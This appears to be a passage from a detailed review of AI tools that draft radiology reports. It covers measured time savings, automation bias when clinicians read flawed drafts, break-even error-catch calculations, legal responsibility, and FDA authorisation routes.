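The trial included 296 patients, but the researchers randomised only twenty junior radiologists, so one group of ten could by chance have contained more fast workers. The statistical test treated the 296 pairs of times as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The trial also timed only the juniors' reporting, not the review and revision that a senior radiologist did before each report was released. Bai and colleagues suggest that clearer drafts might speed up this step too.

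Juniors with drafts also reported pneumonia more often, in 52.4% of patients compared with 36.1% for juniors without drafts, although both groups read the same X-rays. Bai and colleagues think the drafts gave juniors the confidence to turn a phrase like "possible bilateral bronchitis" into a firm diagnosis. The trial had no CT scans to check whether the extra diagnoses were correct, so it is unclear whether they helped patients. If many were wrong, the harm from unnecessary antibiotics would outweigh the benefit of saving 27 seconds of a radiologist's time.

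### Timing radiologists in test conditions

Hong's reader study found a much larger percentage reduction in reading time. According to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*, five radiologists read 758 X-rays from PadChest, a public archive, in late 2023, first without help and later with drafts from AIRead, the Soombit.ai model that did best in the Seoul comparison. Average reading time fell 42%, from 34.2 seconds to 19.8. The radiologists also became better at detecting some abnormalities. For example, their sensitivity for abnormalities of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, rose from 77.7% to 87.4%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the session with drafts always came second. One of the five became slower, and the researchers noted that this reader distrusted the drafts throughout.

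*Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool that suggests the next few words in grey as the radiologist types, which the radiologist can accept by pressing Tab. Three radiologists in Munich reported on 50 archived chest X-rays twice, with and without the tool, in random order. Average writing time fell from 114.3 seconds to 105.4 with the tool, a saving of 7.8% that could be due to chance. One radiologist was 27% faster, another 11% faster and the third 9% slower. The two faster radiologists accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, and the slower one accepted 41%.

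All three agreed in a questionnaire that the tool made them write faster, including the one who was slower with it when timed. A hospital that judges a pilot by asking its radiologists whether the drafts save time could easily get the wrong answer.

Pellegrini and colleagues also report that the tool cut reporting time by 18.3% for complex reports and increased it by 12.7% for simple ones, though the increase was not statistically significant. They sorted the reports by how long each had taken without AI, which introduces regression to the mean. A report that took unusually long without AI, perhaps because the radiologist got distracted or retyped a sentence, will tend to go faster on another attempt with any tool, and an unusually quick one will tend to go slower. Some of the apparent benefit for complex reports is therefore probably an artefact. Sorting by the number of findings avoids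 this problem, and when the researchers did so, X-rays with a single finding saved the most time, about 23%.

The largest time savings came from a system in Singapore that doesn't use a VLM. Sridharan and colleagues combined detection software from the Korean company Lunit, which looks for ten findings, with a tool that shows each suspected finding as a tag. The radiologist accepts or rejects each tag, and the tool fills in a structured template. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays in their usual way and, after a four-week gap, reported the same X-rays with the system. The median time per report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds.

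Several features of the study inflate that figure. The assisted session always came second, and the radiologists had to use the tool. PACS timed the first session, apparently in whole minutes, while the AI platform timed the second to a fraction of a minute, so rounding alone could shift a short reading time considerably. Even so, a 73% drop is too large for these problems to explain fully, and it suggests that filling in a template with a few clicks can be faster than editing prose.

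### The companies' own figures

Mosaic Clinical Technologies, Cognita's parent, cites an 18% increase in interpretation efficiency for its chest X-ray drafts, based on preliminary internal data (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* reports a confidence interval of 43% to 54% for the 49% cut in Harrison.ai's pilot reader study.

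"Efficiency" is ambiguous here. If Mosaic means reports per hour, its 18% increase equals a 15% cut in time per report, almost the same as the 15.5% cut Northwestern found. If Harrison.ai's figure held up in practice, radiologists could report nearly twice as many scans per hour, a far larger gain than any live study of drafts has found.

Aidoc released results on its drafting tool, First Read, in the week of RSNA's 2026 meeting, focusing on errors rather than speed. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 cases without knowing which reports had used the tool. They found discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%. The study is preliminary and comes from the manufacturer,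 but nearly halving the errors on CT would matter more to patients than saving a few minutes. It would also weaken the fear that drafts save time but make reports less accurate, provided that the two sets of cases were equally difficult.

### Why the savings differ so much

| Study | Setting | Time without help | Time with help | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Live care, voluntary use, X-rays | 189 s | 160 s | 29 s (16%) |
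| Carey | Live care, voluntary use, CT | about 24 min | about 18 min | 5.7 min (nearly 25%) |
| Bai and colleagues | New patients, assigned use, junior radiologists | 148 s | 121 s | 27 s (18%) |
| Health Imaging | Test on public X-rays | 34 s | 20 s | 14 s (42%) |
| Pellegrini and colleagues | Test on public X-rays, suggestions while typing | 114 s | 105 s | 9 s (8%) |
| Sridharan and colleagues | Second reading of the hospital's own X-rays, compulsory use | 2 min | 32 s | about 1.5 min (73%) |

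Hong's reader study reports a saving more than twice as large as Northwestern's in percentage terms, but only half as large in seconds. Her radiologists needed 34 seconds per X-ray without drafts, and Northwestern's needed 189. Radiologists in a reader study don't have to answer phone calls, look up the patient's history or compare three earlier X-rays. Drafts can't speed up those tasks, so they lower the percentage saved in a hospital. Saving the same 14 seconds per X-ray at Northwestern would have cut the time by about 8%. These tasks probably explain much of the gap between the 15% to 18% that researchers measure on X-rays in hospitals and the 42% to 49% in reader studies of full drafts.

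The studies also timed different parts of the work. Pellegrini and colleagues timed only from the first keystroke to the last, which leaves out most of the time spent looking at the image. The 7.8% saving in writing time therefore amounts to a smaller percentage of the total reporting time.

Some tools save more time on normal X-rays than on abnormal ones. In Singapore, the system cut the median time by 90% for normal X-rays, to 12 seconds, and by 36% for critical ones. Time savings were 88% for X-rays with no findings and 43% for those with three or more. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and also found that efficiency gains were concentrated in normal X-rays, though only three of the studies tested generative models. A screening clinic would therefore gain more from such a tool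 than an intensive care unit, where nearly every X-ray is abnormal. In the Janus-Pro-CXR trial, however, drafts saved nearly as large a share of the time on complex cases. That may be because its model writes out descriptions of abnormalities, which a template of ten findings does only in part.

Radiologists seem to save more time on scans within their specialty, although those who spoke to Yildirim and colleagues wanted help most with scans outside it. In Singapore, heart and chest radiologists saved 79% of their time, compared with 47% for colleagues from unrelated specialties. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported a similar pattern at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, which studied 39,323 chest CT scans from the year before and the year after it introduced software that assesses lung nodules. Median reporting time fell by 14.6% overall and by 25.0% for chest radiologists.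 Specialists can probably judge more quickly whether the software is right.

### Whether patients get their results sooner

A faster report helps a patient only if it shortens the wait, and most of the wait happens before the radiologist opens the scan. In a busy department, spending less time on each report can shorten that wait considerably. The simple queue model used earlier for computer servers can estimate the effect, with one radiologist in place of the server. If X-rays take 189 seconds each and keep the radiologist busy 95% of the time, the average wait for a finished report is 63 minutes. If each X-ray takes 160 seconds instead and they arrive at the same rate, the radiologist is busy 80% of the time and the average wait drops to about 14 minutes.

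Real departments are more complicated, with several radiologists and urgent cases that jump the queue, but the effect goes in the same direction. Waits stay shorter only if the hospital doesn't fill the saved time with more work. If it sends the radiologist enough extra X-rays to take up 95% of his or her time again, the wait rises back to 53 minutes. The hospital would then get more reports from each radiologist, but patients would wait about as long as before.

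No study here has shown such a drop in live use. Sridharan and colleagues report that median turnaround fell from 676 minutes to 56, but they measured it from the start of the radiologist's session and warn against reading it as patients' waiting time. The tool can also explain only part of the reduction. Each radiologist had about 130 X-rays, and saving 1.5 minutes on each would cut the median turnaround by roughly 100 minutes. The other 500 or so probably reflect a difference between the sessions, since the radiologists did the first amid routine work over several weeks and the second from a saved batch. The triage worked as intended. With it, median turnaround was 19 minutes for critical X-rays and 64 for normal ones, while without it turnaround was about the same for both.

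There is better evidence from Northwestern that drafts could get urgent results to doctors sooner. From February to April 2024, Huang and colleagues ran a second program in shadow deployment to search the model's drafts for unexpected pneumothoraces that needed action. It flagged 78 of 97,651 X-rays, and 56 of those showed a pneumothorax according to the radiologist's final report. It caught 24 of the 33 cases it should have flagged. A flag was typically ready 24 seconds after the examination, whereas radiologists typically notified the patient's doctors after 24.5 minutes.

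The difference would have been under half an hour for most patients but much longer for a few. One patient went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. Since the program alerted nobody, the study cannot show how much sooner doctors would have acted. None of the 21 studies that Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues reviewed measured patients' outcomes.

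### Why radiologists leave the tools unused

Radiologists at Northwestern varied widely in how much they used the voluntary tool. Among the 12 who used it for chest X-rays, the middle half used it on between 49 and 938 X-rays each. Some of that variation reflects how many X-rays each radiologist reads and when their section got the tool, so it doesn't show how many disliked it. But Hong's sceptical reader and the Munich radiologist who refused most suggestions both lost time, and a radiologist who loses time with a tool would have good reason to stop using it.

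Aidoc told MedTech Dive in an interview about First Read that radiologists who get bad drafts often enough would "rather start from scratch". Bad drafts are harder to avoid with long CT reports. A draft with 40 statements, each 98% likely to be right, has only a 45% chance of containing no mistake, and the radiologist may have to scroll through several hundred slices to find the mistake. Drafts could save the most time on CT, but they are also hardest to check there.

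Unwanted alerts also take up radiologists' time. In Singapore, radiologists removed at least one of the AI's suggested findings from 46.7% of X-rays. They still worked faster because rejecting a tag takes one click, but a tool that made them rewrite a sentence each time would have saved less time. At Erasmus, reporting times for emergency scans rose by 7.1% after the nodule software was introduced, while times for other scans fell. Emergency doctors rarely ask about small nodules, so the extra findings may have given radiologists more work. Northwestern's program raised only about one flag a day across the whole hospital group, partly because it used the draft's wording to filter out pneumothoraces that doctors already knew about.

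Setting up a model locally takes staff that many hospitals lack. Northwestern trained its model on its own archive and connected it to its health record system. Bai and colleagues adjusted theirs with 11,156 images from 27 Chinese hospitals, and estimate that about 10,000 images are enough to adapt it to a new population. A small rural hospital may have neither the images nor an engineer. Commercial connectors such as HOPPR's Presto, which works without changes to PACS according to Imaging Technology News, can link a model to a hospital's systems, but they don't ensure that the model suits the local patients.

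Cost is the least studied of these obstacles. Sridharan and colleagues did no cost analysis, and Singapore's government paid for their software. The margins seem tight. At an assumed $250 an hour for a radiologist's time, the 29 seconds saved on an X-ray at Northwestern are worth about $2, and the 5.7 minutes saved on a CT scan about $24. At Erasmus, the time saved across 20,000 to 22,000 scans a year equals the work of about half a full-time radiologist. If software, integration and upkeep cost more than the time saved is worth, a hospital would need another reason to buy the software, such as fewer missed findings.

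## Whether clinicians catch the model's mistakes

Fewer missed findings would be a good reason to buy drafting software if radiologists also catch the software's errors. Every company now trying to sell such a tool in the United States relies on radiologists to do this. Aidoc's First Read, for example, leaves oversight and final approval to the radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*. If radiologists tend to accept the drafts they read, the model's errors will enter patients' records in reports signed by a doctor.

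### Why review might work

A radiologist and a model make different mistakes. A tired radiologist who overlooks a small effusion may see it once the model's draft mentions it. The radiologist can also delete a rib fracture that the model invented, so the finished report could be better than either would produce alone.

Some comparisons of finished reports support the idea that clinicians catch the model's mistakes. Reviewers at Northwestern found no loss of accuracy in reports that began as model drafts. In Aidoc's larger study, Imaging Technology News reports, blinded specialists agreed with 96.2% of chest X-ray reports written with First Read and 93.9% of those written without it. For CT reports, the figures were 97.0% with First Read and 94.5% without. However, a reviewer normally reads the report while looking at the scan, so a confidently worded sentence that misled the first radiologist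 may mislead the reviewer too.

The drafts may also be good enough that careless checking does limited damage. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large chest X-ray study in which raters accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They found missed abnormalities in 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists'. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) gives similar results for the model MAIRA-X, with faulty sentences in 12.3% of its reports and 11.0% of the originals. But the errors can differ even when the average rates are similar. If a model occasionally misses a large pneumothorax that no radiologist would miss, a department that stops checking its drafts exposes patients to a new risk.

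### What happens when the advice is wrong

Researchers usually measure automation bias by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed a new AI product had generated. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

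| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A more recent experiment, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tracked the eyes of ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI missed a cancer and 14 on which it raised a false alarm (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). When the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% (AuntMinnie, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*). They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Many of them apparently hardly looked at the cancer, rather than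 considering it and dismissing it.

Correct AI advice also changes where radiologists look. Jessie Gommers of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues found that radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This is efficient when the AI has flagged everything important. If radiologists read draft reports the same way, omissions would be the hardest errors to catch, because a report that omits a nodule has no sentence about it to check, unlike a report that invents one.

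A hospital can't tell from these experiments how often its own radiologists would be misled. The AI was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms in one experiment and 28 of 60 in the other, far more often than a hospital would accept from a product. Readers who meet that many errors may grow suspicious, so the bias could be worse with a tool that is nearly always right. But a volunteer reading test images with no patient at stake may check less carefully than a doctor would. A BI-RADS rating is also a single judgement, whereas a draft report contains many statements, some of them easy to check.

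Fluent text might mislead clinicians more than a number would, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. The closest is an experiment by Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital, in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with suggestions and written explanations from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, better-written explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions and more likely to accept wrong ones. One patient had a solitary fibrous tumour in her chest wall. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, with a persuasive account of the CT, and four of five readers agreed.

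Explaining a model's predictions doesn't seem to reliably protect clinicians from its mistakes either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations added, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Part of the problem is that wrong advice can mislead people whether or not it comes from AI. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy under either label. Senior radiologists who edit trainees' drafts presumably run the same risk already, but they know which trainee wrote the draft and what that trainee tends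 to get wrong.

### The pilot with planted errors

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, planted errors in draft reports, so their pilot is closer to the available products than the mammogram experiments are. They divided 20 chest CT scans from the public collection CT-RATE into two matched groups of ten. One board-certified radiologist and two residents reported every scan, each starting from a draft for one group and from a standard template of normal findings for the other.

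GPT-4 produced the simulated drafts by inserting the findings from each scan's original report into a normal template. In half the cases it also added one to three errors, such as an invented or omitted finding. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether or not it was true. An independent radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

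Drafts cut the median reporting time by 24%, from 573 seconds to 435. Reports that began as drafts averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors, compared with 0.38 for those that began as templates. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences when the researchers analyzed drafts with and without planted errors separately. One reader's average time rose with drafts, from 947 seconds to 1,015, although that reader's median fell slightly.

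The error averages work out to 8 errors in 30 reports with drafts and 11 in 29 without (one report was lost to a recording fault). Nineteen errors are too few to show that the two methods are equally safe. A standard calculation from the published averages and their spread puts the true difference between about 0.46 fewer errors per report with drafts and 0.23 more, which would be a rise of about 60%. That range is too narrow because only three people wrote all the reports.

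There is even less evidence on the most important question, whether readers catch the model's mistakes, because only about 15 of the reports began from a draft with planted errors. Even if the readers had corrected every one of those drafts, a true failure rate as high as 18% would still have produced that result one time in 20.

The design also favored the drafts. Apart from the planted errors, they contained the original radiologist's findings, so they were better than a real model's drafts would be. The comparison template described a normal chest, and a reader who forgot to change a line left a false statement in the report. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which one of them co-founded. The pilot is good evidence that drafts can speed up CT reporting in a test. Acosta and colleagues call for a large trial with real drafts before anyone draws conclusions about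 vigilance.

### The EyeFM trial

Eye care, unlike radiology, has a randomised trial that measured whether doctors diagnosed real patients more accurately with a VLM. The trial tested EyeFM, an assistant for ophthalmologists that its developers trained on 14.5 million eye images of five kinds, paired with clinical notes. Wu and colleagues published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, and *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology* (Ashraf, Adams and colleagues, 2026) summarises and assesses it.

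The trial enrolled 668 people at a screening centre in China for patients at high risk of retinal disease. The researchers randomly assigned 16 ophthalmologists, half to work with EyeFM and half as usual, and experts decided the correct diagnosis in each case. Doctors with EyeFM were right in 92.2% of cases and doctors without it in 75.4%, so EyeFM cut wrong diagnoses by about two-thirds. Referral decisions improved by a similar amount. The median score for how complete and standardised the reports were was 37 with EyeFM and 33 without it.

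Patients also seemed to act on the results more often. In the EyeFM group, 70.1% followed advice on managing their condition, compared with 49.1% in the other group. Most patients advised to see a specialist did not go, but 33.7% did in the EyeFM group, compared with 20.2% in the other. The trial did not follow patients long enough to show whether EyeFM helped preserve their sight.

A later analysis helps explain the benefit. The ophthalmologists were better at confirming that an eye was normal, and EyeFM was better at spotting disease. Human review should work best under these conditions, because the doctors could reject the model's false alarms and accept the abnormalities it found that they would have missed.

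The 16.8-point gain is large, but each group contained only eight doctors, so one group may have been more skilled by chance. The doctors working alone were wrong about a quarter of the time, which left a lot of room for improvement. The trial took place at one centre, with mainly middle-aged patients and common retinal diseases. Its main measure was the overall share of correct diagnoses, which can rise even if EyeFM leads doctors to misdiagnose some patients. To measure automation bias, researchers would have to look separately at the cases EyeFM got wrong and count how many doctors followed it.

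### How many errors readers must catch

Whether drafts help overall depends on how many misses they prevent and how many new errors get past the reader. Suppose that radiologists working alone miss something serious in 3% of cases and that drafts rescue 60% of those. The gain is 1.8 percentage points. Suppose also that 5% of drafts contain a serious error. If *c* is the share of those errors that readers catch, the drafts break even when

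$$0.03 \times 0.60 = 0.05 \times (1 - c), \qquad \text{so} \quad c = 1 - \frac{0.018}{0.05} = 0.64$$

In 100,000 X-rays, drafts would prevent 1,800 serious misses and introduce 5,000 serious errors. Readers would have to catch 3,200 of the 5,000 just to end up where they started. The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Drafts with a serious error | Catch rate needed if drafts rescue 60% of misses | Catch rate needed if drafts rescue 30% |
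|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 55% |
| 5% | 64% | 82% |
| 10% | 82% | 91% |

A 5% error rate is fairly optimistic for current models. In the Seoul comparison, 5.3% of the ratings of AIRead's reports were the worst grade, and the other four models did much worse. Which errors count as serious is partly a matter of opinion. *RadMatch* (2026) planted errors in radiology reports and intended them all to be clinically significant, but four radiologists judged 71% of the planted hallucinations insignificant, since an extra finding is often harmless.

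The 64% figure is also a little too strict, because it counts some cases twice. In 1.2% of cases, the reader would have missed the problem alone and the draft doesn't help. If the draft is wrong in all of those, it does no new harm. That leaves 3.8% of cases in which a draft can mislead a reader who would have been right, and the break-even point drops to 53%. Under these assumptions, the true figure lies between 53% and 64%, depending on how often readers ignore correct drafts.

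Measured catch rates fall on both sides of that range. Even the very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment chose the right rating only 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Shen and colleagues (2026) tested two residents on errors in emergency radiology reports, and the residents caught 25% and 50% of the critical omissions. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, by contrast, cites an estimate that experienced radiologists miss no more than 10% of subtle but important errors when they double-check reports. In *RadMatch*, radiologists whose only task was to find errors logged an average of 4.2 in reports that contained five to seven, a catch rate of 60% to 84%.

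Aidoc's results point to a net benefit. If drafts rescued 60% of the misses and 5% of drafts had a serious error, radiologists must have caught between 55% and 72% of those errors for discrepancies on chest X-rays to fall from 4.8% to 3.3%. That is plausible, but with a more accurate model, much less careful readers would produce the same result.

To catch more errors, a department could have radiologists look at the image and form an opinion before opening the draft. This would remove the bias from seeing an answer first but lose some of the time saved. The department could also run a second program over the text. In the test by Shen and colleagues, the language model DeepSeek-R1 found all the critical omissions. In real use it found 117 true errors, but only 56.5% of its warnings were right, so staff would have had to dismiss about 90 false ones. A program that checks only text can detect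 contradictions within a report, but not an invented effusion that fits the rest of it.

### Juniors and experts

Junior clinicians have more to gain from drafts because they miss more. If a junior misses 6% of cases and the other assumptions stay the same, drafts prevent misses in 3.6% of cases, and the junior breaks even by catching 28% of the drafts' serious errors. For an expert who misses 1%, drafts prevent misses in 0.6% of cases, so the expert has to catch 88% of the serious errors to break even. An expert can therefore be much better than a junior at catching errors and still do worse with drafts than without them.

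Song's team found in a separate study that AI help did not significantly improve the accuracy of experienced thoracic radiologists, according to a summary by the medical website Omnicuris. But in the experiment with written explanations, expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion and protected readers more than confidence did. Juniors in the Janus-Pro-CXR trial diagnosed pneumonia more often when they had drafts, either of which may explain the increase: the model's skill or their deference to it.

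Drafts don't always draw juniors away from the image. In a study described in EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting*, eight readers, half of them novices, reported 35 bedside chest X-rays more accurately with AI-filled structured reports. According to *structured reporting improves radiography workflow*, eye tracking showed that structured reporting led novices to look more at the X-ray but hardly changed where experienced readers looked. Novices may have more attention left for the image when they don't have to compose the text. With so few readers and images, the result is encouraging but not firm.

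The effect of working from the model's drafts on junior radiologists over several years is unknown. Experienced radiologists learned to read X-rays without drafts and can use that skill to reject a bad one. A resident who trains entirely with drafts may never acquire the skill, and an experiment lasting a few sessions would not show this.

### When radiologists stop editing

Hospitals will be tempted to measure quality by the share of drafts that radiologists sign without changes. A rising share, as in Hong's experiment with KARA-CXR, can be a good sign, because it makes sense for radiologists to rely more on a more accurate model. A study from Seoul National University found that readers changed their minds more often when the AI was more accurate, and detected more lung cancers as a result, according to an RSNA press release.

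Radiologists can accept more drafts because they have come to trust a good product or because they have stopped checking them. The overall acceptance rate can't separate the two, because serious errors are rare. If one draft in 20 contains a serious error, and a department goes from catching all of them to catching none, its acceptance rate rises by at most five percentage points, which a manager could easily mistake for growing trust.

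In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed their assessment of a mammogram after seeing the AI's. When they changed the rating, they sometimes said that the AI had shown them something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, so the AI may have reassured them without making them look again.

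Acceptance also varies between people for reasons unrelated to safety. In the Munich typing test by Pellegrini and colleagues, a board-certified radiologist accepted far more suggestions than a resident did. The radiologist's reports scored about the same on CheXbert-F1 with and without the tool, while the resident's score fell from 0.45 to 0.35. CheXbert-F1 is a crude automatic score and the samples were small, but refusing suggestions didn't guarantee a better report.

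A hospital could tell trust from inattention by looking only at drafts known to be wrong. It could find those drafts through second readings, which reliable monitoring needs anyway, and then check how the first radiologist handled each error. Planting errors in live drafts would be quicker but would put patients at risk unless someone corrected every affected report before a doctor acted on it.

### Responsibility for a signed draft

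When radiologists sign a report, they adopt it as their own reading, whoever or whatever drafted it. In a US malpractice case, the usual question would be whether a reasonably careful radiologist would have made the same mistake. Relying on the draft is unlikely to be much of a defence, because the product's terms require the radiologist to check it. The hospital might share the blame if it skipped training or set a pace that made checking impossible. A patient could also sue the manufacturer over a defective product, but the manufacturer would probably argue that the radiologist had signed the report.

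This arrangement gives the person at the end of the process nearly all the responsibility for errors that the experiments suggest people often miss. It gives radiologists a reason to check but doesn't make them better at finding errors. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the editorial accompanying the study of biased AI predictions warned that the time pressure many clinicians face would probably make automation bias worse.

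Stored drafts may influence radiologists too. Northwestern's server keeps every draft next to the final report. If a radiologist deletes a sentence about a suspected nodule that turns out to be cancer, a lawyer could show the jury the deleted sentence. If the radiologist keeps the sentence and it is wrong, the patient usually gets an unnecessary CT scan and doesn't sue. A cautious radiologist might therefore leave doubtful findings in, which would lead to more follow-up scans and a higher acceptance rate.

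Responsibility is much less clear before a radiologist signs the draft. If an emergency doctor at a hospital such as Hartford HealthCare treats a patient based on an unsigned draft, that doctor would probably be responsible for the decision, but would lack the radiology training that the check is supposed to rely on.

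## What the FDA requires before a report-drafting model can be sold

The FDA has to authorise a report-drafting model before a company can sell it for routine use in the United States, but the agency has not settled what evidence it will ask for. Congress and the FDA designed the existing routes to market for products that do a few defined things, whereas a draft report can contain almost any statement about the chest.

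### Why a drafting model is a medical device

US law defines a medical device mainly by what its maker intends it to do. A product intended for diagnosing disease is a device, whether it is a scanner or software. Using AI does not by itself make a product a device, as the law firm Hall Render notes in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Google can therefore publish MedGemma as a building block for developers without FDA authorisation, but a company that turns it into a product for reading patients' X-rays is selling a device.

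In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. To qualify, a program has to meet four conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or advises a health professional.
- The professional can review the basis for its advice independently and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

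The product has to meet all four criteria, and a model that reads X-rays fails the first. A drafting company could argue that its product meets the other three, since the radiologist has the image and can check every sentence.

The FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers whether the software supports or replaces the professional's judgement, and whether the professional can review its reasoning. Neither factor helps a drafting model, because the condition about images is set by statute, which guidance cannot amend.

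Some drafting software already on sale falls outside the authorisation requirement or close to its edge. Rad AI's impression-writing software does not analyse the image. HOPPR's Presto, on sale since June 2026 according to Imaging Technology News, only assembles drafts from other models' findings. No company may yet sell, for routine use, a generative model that reads the X-ray and writes the report itself. Such a model would still need authorisation if it passed its findings through Presto.

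### The routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need no review before sale. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, which requires the company to prove safety and effectiveness with its own evidence, usually from clinical trials. Most imaging software is in Class II.

Class II devices normally go through 510(k) clearance. The FDA counts about 1,450 AI-enabled devices authorised since 1995, most of them by this route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The company picks a similar device already legally on the market, called the predicate, and must show that the new device has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must also show that the differences raise no new kind of safety question and that the new device is as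 safe and effective as the predicate.

A device with no suitable predicate can go through the De Novo route if its risk is low to moderate. The FDA reviews the device on its own merits, creates a new category for it, and writes "special controls", the testing and labelling requirements that every later device in the category must meet. In 2018, the FDA used this route for Viz.ai's software, which alerts specialists to suspected strokes on CT. Other makers of triage software could then seek 510(k) clearance.

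A drafting tool does not have an obvious predicate. A detection tool's intended use is to mark suspected nodules or fractures, while a drafting tool's is to write a preliminary report on the whole examination. Drafting tools can also make up sentences, such as a comparison with an earlier scan, which is a safety problem that detection tools don't have. De Novo therefore looks like the more natural route for the first drafting tool, unless the FDA decides the risk is high enough for Class III.

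Once the FDA had authorised a first report-drafting tool through De Novo, competitors could compare their products with it. Small losses in accuracy could then accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the first tool's drafts contain a serious error and that the FDA accepts a successor that is up to one percentage point worse. After three successors, each compared with the one before, the rate could be 8%. The FDA could prevent this by writing a fixed minimum standard into the special controls in the first De Novo decision.

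### Thousands of possible statements

A company seeking clearance for a detection tool lists the findings it covers and tests the tool on each. Suppose a drafting tool covers 100 findings. If each can be on the left, the right or both sides, can be small, moderate or large, and can be new, growing, shrinking or unchanged, there are 3,600 different statements to test:

$$100 \times 3 \times 3 \times 4 = 3{,}600$$

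Some of these combinations make no sense, but real reports also mention tubes, old surgery and image quality. Collecting 50 examples of each statement would take up to 180,000 selected X-rays, each with an expert's answer. Rare findings are harder to collect, because 50 examples of a finding present in one X-ray in a thousand would take about 50,000 consecutive patients. Those examples would test only whether the tool catches the finding. In the earlier calculation, showing that it rarely reports a finding that isn't there took about 6,000 healthy patients per finding.

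The FDA accepts that its usual testing of a representative sample may not work for generative devices because "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large," according to a passage quoted by Eglovitch. In a late 2024 paper for an advisory committee, however, FDA staff had described the oversight of generative devices as sharing many similarities with that of other AI devices.

A company has a few ways around the problem. It could group the findings by how dangerous they are and test each group, with separate tests only for emergencies such as a large pneumothorax. It could sample whole reports and count the errors, as Lim and colleagues did in Seoul. Or it could restrict the tool to a fixed list of findings, which makes testing easier but the drafts much less useful.

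### One cleared detector and three uncleared drafting tools

DeepHealth's chest X-ray tool is reportedly one of the first cleared products of its kind to be based on a foundation model (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). It detects and locates a fixed list of problems, including lung nodules, pneumothorax and abnormalities of the mediastinum (the middle of the chest, between the lungs). Even if the underlying model can do more, the radiologist sees only findings from that list, so the company can test each one against expert readings, as makers of older detection software did.

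| Product | What the radiologist gets | US status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHealth chest X-ray tool | Marks on suspected abnormalities from a fixed list | 510(k) clearance, reported in September 2026 |
| Cognita | Draft report on a chest X-ray | Breakthrough designation, not authorised |
| Aidoc First Read | Draft report on a chest X-ray | Breakthrough designation, not authorised |
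| Harrison.ai drafting software | Draft report that also uses earlier images and the patient's history | Breakthrough designation, not authorised |

The products use similar technology but differ in regulatory status because their outputs differ. The DeepHealth clearance shows that a product can contain a foundation model and still be cleared, but it isn't a sign that the FDA is close to clearing models that draft reports.

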